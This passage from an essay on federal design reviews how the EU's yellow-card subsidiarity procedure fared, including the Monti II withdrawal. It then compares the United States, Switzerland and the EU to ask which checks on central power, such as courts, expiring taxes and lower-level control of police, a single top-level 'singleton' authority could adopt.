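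The Commission withdrew the draft that September. In its *Annual Report 2012 on Subsidiarity and Proportionality* (2013), it maintained that the draft had not breached subsidiarity and said it had withdrawn the draft because the European Parliament and the Council were unlikely to pass it. The EPP Group, the main centre-right group in the European Parliament, nevertheless welcomed the withdrawal as an acceptance of the national parliaments' decision.

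The Commission's explanation is plausible. Agence Europe's *Monti II regulation Commission backpedals* notes that the draft needed unanimous support in the Council, and that Poland, the United Kingdom, the Czech Republic and Estonia had said they opposed it. Any one of them could have blocked it. The parliaments may have strengthened their governments' opposition, since chambers in Poland and the United Kingdom were among the twelve. Even so, Monti II is better evidence that a veto can stop a proposal than that a parliamentary warning can.

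The two later yellow cards achieved less. Parliaments issued the second in 2013 against a proposed European public prosecutor, but 20 countries eventually created one without the others. The third, against new rules for workers whom companies send abroad, had no effect. No draft has received an orange card. In both resulting court cases, the court found that the EU had not breached the principle.

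The European Commission's *Annual Report 2024 on the Application of the Principles of Subsidiarity* (2025) counts 252 opinions from national parliaments, only 14 of which claimed a breach of subsidiarity. Perhaps the Commission now avoids proposals that would provoke objections, as a government might choose its policy to avoid an override. But the European Parliament found little evidence that objections lead the Commission to change its drafts significantly, and considers the procedure too cumbersome. A conference of parliamentary committees has asked to lower the yellow-card threshold to a quarter of the votes. The Commission rejects this, according to Agence Europe's *Lowering ‘yellow card’ threshold for national parliaments would require treaty change*.

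### What a singleton could borrow

| | United States | Switzerland | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges the boundary | Judges whom the president and Senate appoint | Mainly voters and cantons | The EU's own court, though some national courts dispute its final say |
| Who controls revenue | The centre, which taxes people directly | The centre, within limits that only voters and cantons can change | The members, who must agree unanimously |
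| Who controls force | The centre has the army; states run most police | The centre has the army; cantons run most police | The members |
| Can units leave? | No | No | Yes, as Britain did in 2020 |

The United States and Switzerland handle force and exit similarly, so the Swiss centre may be more restrained because of who judges the boundary and who controls revenue. But Switzerland is small and stayed out of both world wars, while those wars greatly increased American federal spending. Three cases are too few to separate these possible causes.

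A singleton could not let its units leave, because a unit that left would be free to become a rival. Føllesdal writes that federations tend to drift towards either breaking up or centralising. A singleton would have to prevent a breakup, so it could allow drift only towards centralisation.

A singleton would have no outside competitors, so it would never need to raise taxes to fight a foreign war, which has been a common reason for central governments to grow. But Mill thought a federation would last only if no member was strong enough to defend itself alone. With no foreign enemy, members would need the singleton only for protection from one another and from shared dangers. If those dangers seemed remote, a strong member might no longer see a reason to obey, and the singleton would have to rely more on force.

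A singleton could adopt the Swiss practice of letting taxes expire unless voters renew them, but only for part of its budget. If voters refused to renew the money for its army, it might soon stop being a singleton. A charter could therefore guarantee funding for the force that blocks rivals and end every other programme after ten years unless most lower-level units renewed it. This would make it harder for the singleton to take on new functions, but its most dangerous capability would have permanent funding.

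Lower-level units could also help decide where the top authority's powers end. The charter could require most of them to approve any new power, and could let them choose most of the judges on a court that hears disputes about existing powers. Hamilton and Madison thought the composition of a central authority was a better safeguard than limits on its powers. The growth of the American government suggests they were right not to rely on written limits, but a well-composed court is not enough if the singleton can ignore its rulings.

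The Swiss government would find it hard to ignore a referendum on schools, because the cantons employ the teachers and most of the police. A singleton that used the police and tax collectors of lower-level units would depend on those units in much the same way, except where the threat of force was enough to get compliance.
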